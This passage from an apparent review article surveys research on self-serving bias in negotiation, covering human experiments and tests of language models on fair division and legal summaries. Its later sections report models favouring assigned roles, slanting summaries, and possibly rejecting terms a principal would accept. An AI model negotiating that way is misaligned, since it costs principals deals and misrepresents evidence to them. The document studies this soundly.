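| 3 | $30,000 | $23,000 | $38,000 | $15,000 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $28,000 | $33,000 | $5,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $33,000 | $28,000 | None |
| 6 | $0 | $38,000 | $23,000 | None |

This pair has four rounds in which to make a deal. A pair with a gap of $21,783, the average for the 26 pairs who had not listed their weaknesses, would have three. A gap of $41,800, the average among the pairs that failed to reach a deal, would still leave a settlement range of $8,200 in the first round. Only a gap above $50,000 would rule out a deal from the start. Some of the ten failed pairs may have had gaps that large, but a typical role gap is smaller.

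Optimism about the judge therefore can't be the whole explanation. Two people who cared only about money and understood the fees would have good reason to settle in the first round, when the settlement range is widest and they have paid no fees. Yet even the pairs that settled usually took longer. The averages published by Babcock and colleagues imply that the 17 of 26 pairs that settled took about two and a half rounds on average.

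Suppose the plaintiff in the table considers $40,000 a fair settlement and the defendant considers $22,000 fair, which is about the 1993 gap in fairness judgments. In the first round, she could accept his $22,000 and still expect to be $9,000 better off than at trial, and he could pay her $40,000 and expect to be $8,000 better off. By the third round, neither could accept the other's figure and still expect to do better than at trial, because her minimum has risen to $23,000 and his maximum has fallen to $38,000.

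The bargainers might hold out at the start because they refuse on principle to accept terms they consider unfair. Each might also expect the other to come round because both have read the same file, which is the mistake a naive proposer makes in Kohnz's model. Or they might be bargaining hard, as people do even without bias. In each case, the delay matters because a $15,000 gap that would allow a deal in round one prevents one in round five.

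This could matter for the design of negotiations between agents. If a moderate gap is dangerous because of delay, a cap on the number of rounds might force earlier concessions, or it might just make the impasse come sooner. The accident experiments can't show which, because every pair had six rounds.

### Fairness or optimism

The 1993 experiment offers some evidence that fairness matters more than expectations about the judge. The researchers varied legal costs among students, but this had no significant effect on how often they settled. Under the optimism condition, higher costs should have kept the bargaining range open for longer. Stanley and Coursey also found no increase in settlements when a trial cost more.

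McAdams suggests that students may have based their idea of a fair settlement on the accident alone, and blame for a collision has nothing to do with what the lawyers charge. The gap in fairness judgments also predicted impasse slightly better than the gap in predictions of the award. This evidence is not strong, because the same student wrote both numbers at about the same time, so their effects would be hard to separate statistically, and a failure to find an effect of costs does not prove that there was none.

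The experiment in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining* (2002) supports the same view with evidence on entitlements, meaning people's sense that claims they acquired in the past give them a right to a certain share. The experimenters measured these entitlements and tracked them through the negotiation. Entitlements affected the opening offers, the concessions, how long the bargaining took and whether it ended in agreement, independently of anyone's legal rights.

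Dickinson points out in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* that a bargainer's risk aversion can hide his optimism. Suppose a failed negotiation leads to a lottery that pays $100 or $200 with equal chances, so it is worth $150 on average. A bargainer who dislikes risk might accept $146 to avoid the lottery. If he also believes, too optimistically, that his chance of getting the $200 is 54%, he will hold out for about $150, just as an unbiased person who doesn't mind risk would.

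Dickinson measured people's attitudes to risk by having them choose between safer and riskier lotteries, and their optimism by asking what they expected from an impasse. He also had them bargain over an abstract number for 15 rounds with the same anonymous partner. On average, they were risk-averse and optimistic. More optimistic bargainers had significantly more disputes, but attitudes to risk had no significant effect.

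The result suggests that optimism can cause impasse outside the accident case, even when there is no lawsuit. It also means that the ranges in the table above are probably too narrow, because a risk-averse plaintiff would accept less than her expected payoff at trial and a risk-averse defendant would pay more than his expected cost. Wider ranges make it even harder to blame the failures on predictions of the award alone.

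### Replications

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, fewer pairs settled when people knew their side before reading the file, but the difference was much smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner then used a Bayesian replication analysis to compare how believable rival models were given the new data. The analysis assigned most of the credibility to a null model, in which knowing one's side early has no effect on settlement.

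Hippel and Hoeppner still regard the replication as successful, and they attribute the Bayesian result to the smaller effect in their tightly controlled laboratory. Calling it successful seems a little generous. The result is in the right direction but is weak support, because it fits "no effect" better than it fits the original finding. The 22-point difference from 1995 probably overstates the general effect of knowing one's side.

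A smaller effect would also be much harder to detect. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter needs about 40 pairs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the settlement rate from 94% to 72%, but nearly 500 for a drop from 94% to 89%. An experiment of that size would require a lot of students, but it would be manageable with conversations between language models.

The bias seems to have held up better than its effect on settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner estimated how much of the drop in settlements each measure of bias explained, and found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of it. This agrees with the original ratings of the 16 arguments. But the drop was small to begin with, and because the weights were not randomly assigned, something else could have influenced both the weighing and the settlements.

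The setting might explain why the effect shrank. The original students argued face to face, and an opponent who insists that the accident was entirely your fault may be more annoying in person. But McAdams cites research in which face-to-face bargaining led to more efficient deals than anonymous bargaining, so meeting in person does not generally make agreement harder. Either way, agents that exchange messages will negotiate in conditions closer to a computer laboratory.

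The study by Babcock and colleagues is a partial replication by members of the original team. Of its 26 pairs of business students who knew their sides from the beginning and did nothing to counter the bias, 35% failed to settle, compared with 28% in the 1995 experiment. So the high rate of failure was not limited to one group of students. But the study had no pairs who learned their sides late, so it does not retest the effect that shrank in the other replication.

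### Taking a side without having a stake

Every student in the accident case who had a side also had money or a grade at stake, so the experiments can't show whether having a side would be enough on its own to cause the bias. Landeo quotes the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1987), who argued that self-serving biases "do not occur in the absence of motivational pressures". On this account, people reason towards the conclusion they want by attending to only some of the evidence.

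Some experiments on legal judgment suggest otherwise. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe one in which Simon and colleagues assigned people roles in a case and had them read the evidence. The researchers told participants that a judge had already decided the case and that they would later help to draft the judge's opinion. The participants' own verdicts leaned towards their assigned roles, and their reading of the evidence shifted to support those verdicts.

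The participants gave verdicts and had no settlement of their own to bargain over, so their position was more like that of a language model told to represent somebody. The result doesn't completely refute Kunda, since a person may want to do well in any role. The experiment also doesn't show that biased verdicts lead to lost deals, because nobody in it had to reach an agreement.

The students in the accident case also played the parties rather than their lawyers. Spamann (2024) cites an objection by Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin that parties and advocates have different roles. Advocates might be more detached because they have less to lose, or more partisan because their job is to argue for one side. Which is true matters for AI agents that negotiate for principals, and studies of lawyers and professional negotiators provide more direct evidence.

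## Field studies and people who negotiate for a client

When a teachers' union and a school board negotiate salaries, both sides can argue from what other districts pay. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) predicted that the districts unions considered comparable would pay higher salaries than the districts boards considered comparable, and that strikes would be more common where this salary difference was larger. A survey and field data on contract negotiations in Pennsylvania supported both predictions.

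Suppose five neighbouring districts pay average salaries of $26,000, $27,000, $28,000, $29,000 and $30,000. A union that compares itself with the top three will conclude that its teachers should earn $29,000, while a board that looks at the bottom three will conclude that they should earn $27,000. Both choices may be defensible, since the best-paying districts might have similar exam results to the teachers' own district, and the worst-paying ones a similar tax base. The two sides can disagree without hiding anything or getting a number wrong. Thompson and Loewenstein argue that this kind of ambiguity lets people interpret fairness in their own favour.

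The study shows that a role gap can appear among people in real negotiations. In their later review, Babcock and Loewenstein say that it also demonstrates the effect of the bias on strikes, but a correlation can't establish that. A bitter dispute might widen the difference between the lists, since a union leader who has spent weeks on a picket line may come to see the better-paid districts as the obvious comparison. Variation in local salaries might also cause both the difference and the strikes. If every nearby district pays about $28,000, the salaries on the two lists can hardly differ. If salaries range from $22,000 to $34,000, the lists can differ widely, but each side will also find it harder to guess what the other would accept, and private information could then lead to strikes even without bias.

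People also choose which side to join. Somebody who thinks teachers are underpaid is more likely to lead a union than to run for a school board, so the lists might have differed even if taking a side had no effect on anyone's judgment. And a negotiator who gives a researcher the list she uses at the bargaining table may just be continuing to advocate. Landeo points out more generally that researchers outside the laboratory may see how a negotiation ended but rarely see enough of what happened in it to isolate the cause.

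### Lawyers with real clients

Union and school board negotiators act for other people, although a union negotiator who teaches also gets any raise the union wins. Lawyers are more like AI agents because the money at stake is mostly the client's, unless the lawyer's fee is a share of the award.

Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked litigators what minimum outcome they were aiming for in a pending case, and how likely they were to achieve it. The lawyers were generally overconfident. But Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, point out that the researchers didn't ask whether these goals reflected a prediction of the trial's outcome or a sense of what would be fair.

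Stark and Milyavsky also describe a 2008 study by Randall Kiser and colleagues of about 2,000 California civil cases that went to trial. In 61% of cases, the plaintiff had rejected an offer better than the trial result, losing $43,100 on average. Defendants made the same mistake in only 24% of cases, but it cost them $1,140,000 on average. Lawyers with more years of experience did no better.

These are large losses, but bad luck could produce a similar pattern. Suppose ten plaintiffs each have a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 million, and each turns down $90,000. Ignoring legal costs, every refusal is reasonable because each claim is worth $100,000 on average. Yet about nine of the plaintiffs will get nothing, and about one defendant will have to pay $1 million instead of $90,000. The study also covers only negotiations that failed, so it can't show how often lawyers judge their cases well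 and settle.

Studies of practising lawyers have the same selection problem as studies of union leaders. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, note that lawyers often choose their field, their side within it, their firm and their clients. A lawyer who represents injured workers may have sympathized with them before taking the work. To find out whether representing somebody changes a person's beliefs, researchers need advocates who didn't choose their side.

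### Advocates who did not choose their side

Eigen and Listokin studied advocates in moot courts, the mock appeals that law students argue as part of their training. Over two years, they surveyed students at four American law schools after the competitions. The students overwhelmingly thought that the legal merits favoured the side they had argued. Legal writing instructors tended to rate the more overconfident students as worse advocates, so arguing well does not seem to require the bias.

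Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, writes that the assignment of sides was effectively random at three of the four schools. But the students had worked on their cases for a median of more than 30 hours, and Spamann wanted to know whether the bias takes that long to develop. He had 391 law students argue an insider-trading case in groups of three, with one student for the government, one for the defendant and one playing a Supreme Court justice. In most semesters, they learned their roles in class, spent 15 to 30 minutes reading roughly 1,200 words, argued for 10 minutes and then predicted the winner in an anonymous survey.

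Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The justices fell in between, at 40%. In one semester, when students learned their roles five days in advance, the gap was almost the same (29 percentage points), but that group was too small for a precise comparison.

Spamann notes that an average gap of 30 points could arise even if 70% of the students were unbiased. In that case, the 70% would have made the same prediction from either side, and the other 30% would have predicted a win for whichever side they represented.

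Spamann's students had no client and had finished arguing when they made their predictions, so they had little reason to keep advocating. In an experiment by Engel and Glockner, lay people sketched the pleadings in a criminal case as interns for the prosecution or the defence. A reward of 100 euros for accurately predicting the ruling did not reduce their bias, which continued after they gave up the role. This makes it unlikely that they were pretending to believe in their side.

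### Debaters before and after the debate

Law students are beginners, and more practice at arguing either side might make people better at keeping their own judgment separate. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested this at four international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random and debaters have 15 minutes to prepare without research. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters across 19 motions before they knew the motion, after they had prepared, and after the hour-long debate.

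Some questions concerned facts that would help one side. When the motion criticised the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. Debaters also estimated how likely the side proposing the motion was to win most of the debates in *other* rooms, so confidence in their own talent did not affect the estimate. More accurate answers to both kinds of question gave debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize.

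Before they knew their sides, the debaters who would propose the motion and those who would oppose it had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, proposers rated facts that favoured the motion as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also rated the proposing side's chances in the other rooms 5.9 points higher. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The factual gap was larger than the 4.6-point difference associated with the debaters' own political leanings. However, most of them leaned left, so politics may divide other groups more.

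Both gaps appeared before anyone had given a speech, so arguing aloud can't have caused them. Hearing the other side for an hour didn't clearly reduce them. The factual gap fell to 5.1 points, and the confidence gap rose slightly in the competitions where the researchers measured it twice, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The debaters apparently listened, because they could name more arguments for the opposing side after the debate (3.5) than before it (2.8).

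The factual gap was 10 points among less experienced debaters and about 4 points among more experienced ones, but the gap in confidence was no smaller among the more experienced. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros did not reduce the factual gap. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but that drop could be due to chance. Adjudicators, who come from the same debating community, predicted the size of the gap in confidence almost exactly, so debaters show the bias even though people with a lot of debating experience know about it.

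Part of the explanation seems to be that people think of more arguments for their own side and then don't correct for this. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. These estimates are less certain than the gaps themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned the sides but not the number of arguments.

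The effects are also small, about a fifth of the average that Schwardmann and colleagues calculate from earlier laboratory experiments. The researchers suggest that those experiments may have used unusually divisive topics and that journals may have favoured large effects. The effects also varied greatly between motions. The factual gap was more than three times its average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and small or absent on some others.

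### Lawyers for the two sides of the accident case

Stark and Milyavsky come closest to a direct comparison between representatives and clients, because they gave the Texas road-accident file to people playing lawyers. Their 468 participants, students at 12 American law schools, were randomly assigned to represent the plaintiff or the defendant. The researchers raised all the sums in the case by 50% for inflation, added brief instructions on Texas law, and offered gift cards worth $50 or $100 for the guesses closest to the judge's award. Half of the students received a prompt designed to reduce bias, so the best comparison with the 1993 experiment uses the 232 who did not.

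Among those 232 students, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted an average award of about $51,500 and the defendant's lawyers predicted about $43,300. For a fair settlement, their averages were about $55,500 and $39,100. Dividing the gaps by 1.5 reverses the adjustment for inflation and makes them comparable with the original ones:

| | Students playing the parties (1993) | Students playing their lawyers |
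|---|---|---|
| **Gap in predicted award** | $14,527 | $5,448 |
| **Gap in fair settlement** | $17,709 | $10,901 |

The gap in the lawyers' predictions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the gap in their fairness judgments easily met it. Predictions alone would rarely prevent a deal here, because under the optimism condition, the unadjusted prediction gap of $8,172 would eliminate the bargaining range only if the two sides' combined trial costs were lower than that. Disagreement about fairness could still prevent a deal. Most instructors had their students negotiate the case afterwards, but Stark and Milyavsky did not study those negotiations, so their results can't show whether the lawyers' bias cost their clients a settlement.

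The bias was stronger in students with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a preference for any definite answer over ambiguity. People with this trait tend to form a view early and then resist changing it. The students' need for closure was scored from 1 to 6 using a 42-item questionnaire they answered before reading the case. Each additional point was associated with a $14,260 larger gap between the two sides' valuations, averaged across their predictions and fairness judgments. Most scores were close together, so a full point is a large difference. Across all 468 students, the gap was about $3,200 for those one standard deviation below the average score and $15,200 for those one standard deviation above it.

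Stark and Milyavsky found a statistically significant bias in predictions only among the 14% of students with the highest scores. In fairness judgments, all but the 11% with the lowest scores showed a significant bias. But these cutoffs depend partly on sample size, and students below them could still have a bias too small for the study to detect. Still, the finding suggests that an average gap between roles can hide large differences between representatives.

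### Whether a representative sees more clearly

Having less at stake might help a representative judge a case more objectively than the client does. The smaller gaps among Stark and Milyavsky's lawyers fit this idea. But the two experiments also differed in participants, rewards and the wording of the fairness question, and Stark and Milyavsky's students worked online without supervision. The 1993 students said what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair, while the later students said what they themselves considered fair, a question that probably invited more partisan answers.

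Even the size of the difference between lawyers and parties is uncertain. Stark and Milyavsky put the fairness gap at nearly the same size for both, 0.49 standard deviations for the lawyers and 0.53 for the parties. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate 1.09 for the same parties, which would make the lawyers less than half as biased. The lawyers' prediction gap is smaller than the parties' by either calculation.

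Stark and Milyavsky think a more likely reason for the smaller prediction gap is that law school teaches students to anticipate judges. Their data offer little support for this, because the students' year in law school had no significant effect on any measure. In the 1993 experiment, the answers of the 80 law students also did not differ significantly from those of the undergraduates. An experiment would have to randomly assign people to play either a client or that client's lawyer to separate the effect of being a representative from these other differences.

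Alternatively, representatives may absorb the client's view by working on the client's behalf, and the evidence mostly favours this explanation. Moot-court students, Spamann's students and the debaters had no client's money at stake, yet they still came to favour the side they were assigned. Having less at stake may weaken the bias, especially in predictions, but does not seem to remove it.

These advocates may have had other motives, since debaters want to win and students may feel some loyalty to a position they have just defended. For a language model, the tendency to think up more arguments for one side is probably the more relevant cause. An agent that drafts its principal's case and then estimates what the case is worth would do much the same work as a debater in those 15 minutes of preparation.

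## Tests of whether language models judge fairness and evidence in favour of an assigned side

An experimenter can test the same language model on both sides of a dispute, which wasn't possible with the students in the accident case. The experimenter tells the model that it is the plaintiff, then starts a new conversation and tells it that it is the defendant. Nothing carries over from the first conversation, and a gap between the two answers can't be due to the plaintiffs happening to be more combative people.

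Researchers have tried versions of this test with small division problems, where the model says who should get which item, and with court decisions, where it chooses which facts to include in a summary.

### One division problem from several seats

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, three people have to share four items that they value differently. If their names are Ann, Ben and Cleo, one of the problems looks like this:

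| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| **Ben** | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| **Cleo** | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

If Ann gets B, Ben gets C, and Cleo gets A and D, their payoffs are 47, 48 and 43. This division is envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's items to their own. If Ann gets C, Ben gets A, and Cleo gets B and D, everyone's payoff is 45. If Ann gets B, Ben gets A, and Cleo gets C and D, the payoffs are 47, 45 and 52, so the worst-off person gets 45 instead of the 43 in the envy-free division. Cleo does best under this last division and could defend it honestly, as people could defend either principle in Messick and Sentis's pay questionnaire.

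The researchers asked four models from 2024 for the fairest division, 100 times each. They then asked again after telling each model that it was one of the people in the problem, and did the same with a second problem that had different values. The table shows each model's most common answer as Ben's payoff followed by Cleo's, with the payoff for the model's role in bold.

| | Outsider | Playing Ben | Playing Cleo |
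|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem 1** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93, 20 | **48**, 20 | 45, **25** |
| Llama 3 70B | 93, 20 | **93**, 20 | 93, **20** |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48, 43 | **48**, 43 | 48, **23** |
| GPT-4o | 48, 43 | **48**, 43 | 45, **52** |
| **Problem 2** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40, 52 | **40**, 54 | 20, **97** |
| Llama 3 70B | 20, 97 | **20**, 97 | 20, **97** |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60, 52 | **40**, 54 | 40, **54** |
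| GPT-4o | 60, 52 | **20**, 97 | 60, **54** |

(Cleo's rise from 52 to 54 in Problem 2 is not a gain. The versions with a role used slightly different values, and she gets the same item.)

GPT-4o's answers to Problem 1 look like the human bias. As an outsider it chose the envy-free division, but when it played Cleo it switched to the one that gives Cleo 52. In Problem 2 it did the opposite, giving each person more when it played the other one. When it played Ben, it kept 20 and gave Cleo 97, and when it played Cleo, it gave Ben 60.

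In Problem 2, Gemini favoured its own role, giving Cleo 97 when it played Cleo but only 54 when it played Ben. In Problem 1 it did the opposite, giving Ben 93 as an outsider but only 48 when it played Ben. Llama chose the same division whatever its position, giving each item to whoever valued it most, even when this left its own role with 20 and another with 93.

A role can change a model's answer without changing it in the role's favour. An agent that gives its own side 20 when an outsider would give it 60 won't cause many impasses.

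### Sacrifices that help nobody

Some of the apparent generosity looks more like miscalculation. When Claude played Cleo in Problem 1, her payoff fell from 43 to 23 because Claude left item D out of the division. Item D was worth 20 to Cleo and almost nothing to Ann or Ben, so nobody gained from leaving it out. Gemini's loss of 45 in Ben's role also came from discarding an item that Cleo valued at 23.

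Claude's other sacrifice was not specific to its role. In Problem 2, Ben's payoff fell from 60 to 40 when Claude played Ben, which suggests self-sacrifice when Claude is compared with an outsider. But the payoff fell by the same amount when Claude played Cleo, so Claude's answers from the two seats show no role gap.

Comparing answers between assigned roles is safer than comparing participants with outsiders, because the prompts for participants and outsiders differ in more than the role. Problem 2, for example, listed the people and items in a different order when the model had a role. In a separate check on Problem 1, shuffling the order of the people without giving the model a role made Claude's most common answer 73 percentage points less common.

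The division a model proposes may also be a poor guide to what it considers fair. In Problem 2, GPT-4o, acting as an outsider, proposed the perfectly equal division once in 100 attempts, but picked it more than 80% of the time when choosing from a short list. The researchers found that models often hand out items one at a time to whoever values them highly, which rarely produces an equal division. A model might therefore prefer an equal division but fail to find it without being shown it.

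The table also leaves out a good deal of variation. GPT-4o's most common answer made up 20% to 43% of its responses, depending on the problem and role, so its average payoffs could look different.

People did not clearly favour themselves in this task either. The problems come from a 2007 questionnaire by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. In Problem 2, 28% of people answering as outsiders chose the division that was best for Ben, compared with 34% of people answering as Ben. The two sets of answers did not differ significantly. Participants divided imaginary items, with no opponent and no complicated evidence to interpret, so the task may be too simple to produce much bias in anyone.

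### Strict standards for a model's own share

All the models in that experiment are more than two years old. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, and compared their answers with those 150 people had given to the same questions. Each person or model played one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure, and judged whether their own share was acceptable.

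In one example, you are one of four pirates dividing a treasure worth $241 to you, and you receive a jacket and a rum barrel worth $58 together. The other pirates' shares are worth $17, $73 and $93 to you. Your share is not envy-free, because you would prefer either of the last two, and it is not proportional, because it is worth less than a quarter of the total ($60.25). It does meet a relaxed standard of proportionality, because adding a single item, such as the trophy worth $13 to you, would bring it above a quarter.

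People and models ranked these standards in the same order, but most models were much less willing to accept the relaxed one:

| Shares judged acceptable | Envy-free | Proportional | One item short of proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 64% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 53% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0.3% |
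| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100% | 47% | 0.7% |

Han and colleagues compared two versions of the question, one showing only the respondent's own share and the other showing everyone's. Both used proportional shares and two kinds that fell short of proportional. When shown only its own share, GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% of the time, the rate it would reach by accepting every proportional share and no others. When shown everyone's shares, it accepted only 19% of the time, apparently because someone else often had a share that was better for the model. People's acceptance rate rose from 80% to 86% when they were shown everyone's shares.

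Han and colleagues only asked for judgments in the first person, so their results can't separate self-serving bias from a strict standard applied to everyone. For example, if GPT-5.6-Terra rejected a $58 share for itself, that would be self-serving only if it would find the same share acceptable for another pirate. They recommend testing impartial observers next.

A little evidence suggests that a model can be strict without having a stake. In the older division experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed envy-free divisions 51% of the time, compared with 44% for people, and it was an outsider in most of the problems. But that experiment tested a different model on a different task.

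Strictness could still lose a principal a deal. Items that can't be split often have no envy-free division, as when two siblings inherit one piano. Han and colleagues warn that a model might hold out for a better guarantee and reject terms that its principal would have accepted. Two such agents could deadlock even with no role gap between them. The experiment doesn't show that they would, because the model lost nothing by calling a share unacceptable. A negotiating agent that would otherwise get nothing might well call $58 unfair but still accept it.

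### Wanting a better share

Instead of saying whether their share was acceptable, some participants chose between keeping it and swapping with another pirate. The researchers counted keeping it as a judgment that it was fair. People found their shares acceptable 73% of the time but chose to keep them only 31% of the time.

The obvious explanation is that people can accept a share and still want a better one, so a swap measures desire more than fairness. GPT-5.6-Terra gave similar rates for the two questions, 30% and 26%. DeepSeek-R1's rates differed in the opposite direction, 25% and 46%, so it often kept the kind of share that it tended to call unacceptable.

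The models' written reasoning supports this reading. Han and colleagues used another language model to label the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4-14B. When asked about swapping in a division that was not envy-free, the three models reasoned mainly about their own payoff in 65% to 97% of cases. When asked about acceptability, they more often checked whether the share was proportional or envy-free. Labels from a second model, made by a different company, agreed substantially with the first set. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that determined its answer.

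In one version of the swap question, participants also knew how much each pirate valued the shares, so the researchers could see who would gain from each swap. The percentages below cover only questions in which that kind of swap was possible.

| Swaps chosen | People | GPT-5.6-Terra | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only the chooser | 72% | 99% | 35% |
| Leaves neither side worse off | 48% | 85% | 85% |
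| Helps the other pirate at the chooser's expense | 17% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma-3-27B made the costly swap 2% of the time, and the other six models never did. Han and colleagues describe this as more self-interested than human behaviour, which was true of most of the models. But it is weak evidence of bias in judging fairness, because a pirate can see what is fair and still decline to trade a $60 share for a $40 one.

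A model negotiating on somebody's behalf should refuse such a trade. It should also accept deals that benefit both sides, and the models did that more reliably than people. The swaps that helped only the chooser are harder to assess. A loyal agent might accept them too, but DeepSeek-R1 refused most of them, which would be a problem for a principal who wanted a tough negotiator.

Assigning a personality had little consistent effect. Han and colleagues told some models that they were generous and cared about others, and told other models that they were selfish and cared only about themselves. Either instruction could raise or lower acceptance, depending on the model and the type of share. However, these instructions described a character, and giving a model a job, such as representing a seller, may affect it differently.

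### Training on human judgments

If models are stricter than people, one response is to train them on people's answers. Han and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning Phi-4-14B and Gemma-3-27B, which means training the existing models further on a small set of examples.

Phi-4-14B agreed with people more often afterwards on the acceptability question, but it had mostly learned to give the majority answer rather than to tell acceptable shares from unacceptable ones. People said yes to that question about 73% of the time, so a model that always said yes would agree with them about that often. Gemma-3-27B got worse, and its accuracy on the swap question fell by more than 40%.

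The researchers suspect the dataset was too small. It contains 1,500 answers to 372 questions, and people often disagreed about the same share. When three out of four people accept a share, no single answer can match all four, and a model that always gives the majority answer hides the disagreement. Agents that all learn the majority view would misrepresent a principal in the minority.

More data of the same kind might not reduce self-serving bias, because every answer in the dataset is a person's judgment of their own share. If people are too easily dissatisfied with their own shares, a model that imitates them perfectly will reproduce that bias. Training against it would require judgments from people who have no side, or from the same people on different sides.

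### Court decisions summarised for one side

Division problems have clear numbers and no evidence to interpret. The human experiments found the bias in how people weighed testimony and arguments, so legal material should give a model more opportunity to favour its side.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. The models summarised each decision four times, once with no role and three times in an assigned role. The roles were judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer in criminal cases, and judge and a lawyer for each side in private-law cases.

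As an initial check, another OpenAI model, o3-mini, compared o1's summaries with neutral ones from a Swiss law blog. It listed the legal points that the summary had left out and gave a bias score from 0 to 10. A judge's summary averaged about 6.5. Relative to that, the other roles scored:

| Role | Difference from the judge |
|---|---|
| Respondent's lawyer | +0.57 |
| Plaintiff's lawyer | +0.50 |
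| Defence lawyer | +0.48 |
| Prosecutor | +0.15 |

All four differences are statistically significant, and o1 scored about the same when it repeated a summary for the same role. But a bias score of 6.5 out of 10 is odd for an impartial judge. The score depends on what a summary omits from the blog's version, so any summary with a different emphasis will look biased. The score also doesn't show which side benefited. The instructions to o3-mini named the role and described the summary as tailored to support it, which may have made the model more likely to find bias.

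The main analysis avoids some of these problems. Models extracted the facts and legal arguments from each decision and labelled each one as favourable or unfavourable to one party (the defendant in criminal cases, the plaintiff in private ones). They then checked which of these points each summary included. A summary that includes 60% of the points favouring the defendant and 50% of those against him leans towards him by 10 percentage points.

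Subtracting the lean for one side from the lean for the other gives something close to a role gap. A positive number means that the summaries differed in the direction of the assigned roles. Two models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, did the labelling separately:

| Difference in lean (percentage points) | GPT-4o's labels | DeepSeek's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal: defence lawyer against prosecutor, facts | 1.1 | 2.2 |
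| Criminal: defence lawyer against prosecutor, arguments | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Private: plaintiff's lawyer against respondent's, facts | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Private: plaintiff's lawyer against respondent's, arguments | 0.6 | −2.4 |

Seven of the eight differences are in the expected direction, but only the one for criminal arguments is sizeable. The differences also vary depending on which models wrote the summaries and extracted the points, often by more than their own size.

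Summaries written in the role of defence lawyer favoured the defendant less in their selection of facts than summaries written with no role. They leaned towards the defendant by 1 to 4 points, compared with almost 5 points for the no-role summaries, so it would be hard to call them distorted on this measure. Cho and colleagues suggest that an ordinary summary may naturally follow the party who is seeking relief or defending against charges.

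Human readers saw a much larger difference. Three people with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases. In the five criminal cases, they judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The readers agreed with one another only moderately in criminal cases and less in private ones.

The slant may lie more in the wording and order of the points than in which points the summaries include. Summaries for lawyers generally contained fewer of the court's facts than those for a judge or for no role, even though o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words, against 380 for a judge. The extra words were probably argument.

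### Following instructions or believing the client

The prompts make this result hard to interpret as bias. The lawyers were told to summarise the legal arguments that would help their client, then the facts supporting those arguments, and then to answer the other side's likely objections. A model that leaves out unhelpful facts under these instructions is doing what the user asked.

Cho and colleagues measured advocacy, though they describe the result as motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in support of a conclusion one wants. They never asked a model what it thought of the case, so the experiment offers almost no evidence about what models believe. The result is still useful, because a user who asks for a summary as a lawyer may not realise how much is missing.

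The prosecutor role is a better test because its prompt did not ask for help with winning. Swiss prosecutors have a legal duty to investigate evidence on both sides, and the prompt told the model to consider both incriminating and exonerating facts. Cho and colleagues conclude that summaries tend to favour the assigned role even when the prompt contains instructions like these.

The prosecutor's results give this conclusion only weak support. On legal arguments, the prosecution summaries leaned against the defendant by 9 to 11 points, but the judge's summaries also leaned against him, by 7 to 10. Both prompts gave the same steps, asking for the facts and then for the legal arguments as a syllogism, and this format may follow the court's own reasoning. Prosecutors won 57% of the criminal cases, so faithful summaries might well contain more arguments against the defendant.

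The prosecutor's low bias score could mean that the instruction to consider both sides worked, or that a model doesn't become very partisan unless someone asks it to. The experiment had only one version of the role, so the instruction's effect remains unknown. Measuring it would require a second prosecutor whose prompt differs only in omitting the instruction.

The lawyers were told to anticipate the other side's objections and refute them. This supposedly balancing instruction was not really a request for balance, because a lawyer can think carefully about every objection and become more convinced that they all fail.

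### When an agent relies on its own summary

An agent that argues for one side can form a mistaken belief about the case if it later relies on what it wrote. Cho and colleagues point out that models increasingly work in several steps, using the summary from one step as the input to the next. Suppose a file contains ten facts in favour of each side, and an agent preparing the plaintiff's case writes a summary with eight of the plaintiff's facts and six of the defendant's. If the agent then estimates the value of the case from the summary alone, it is using evidence that favours the plaintiff more than the full file does.

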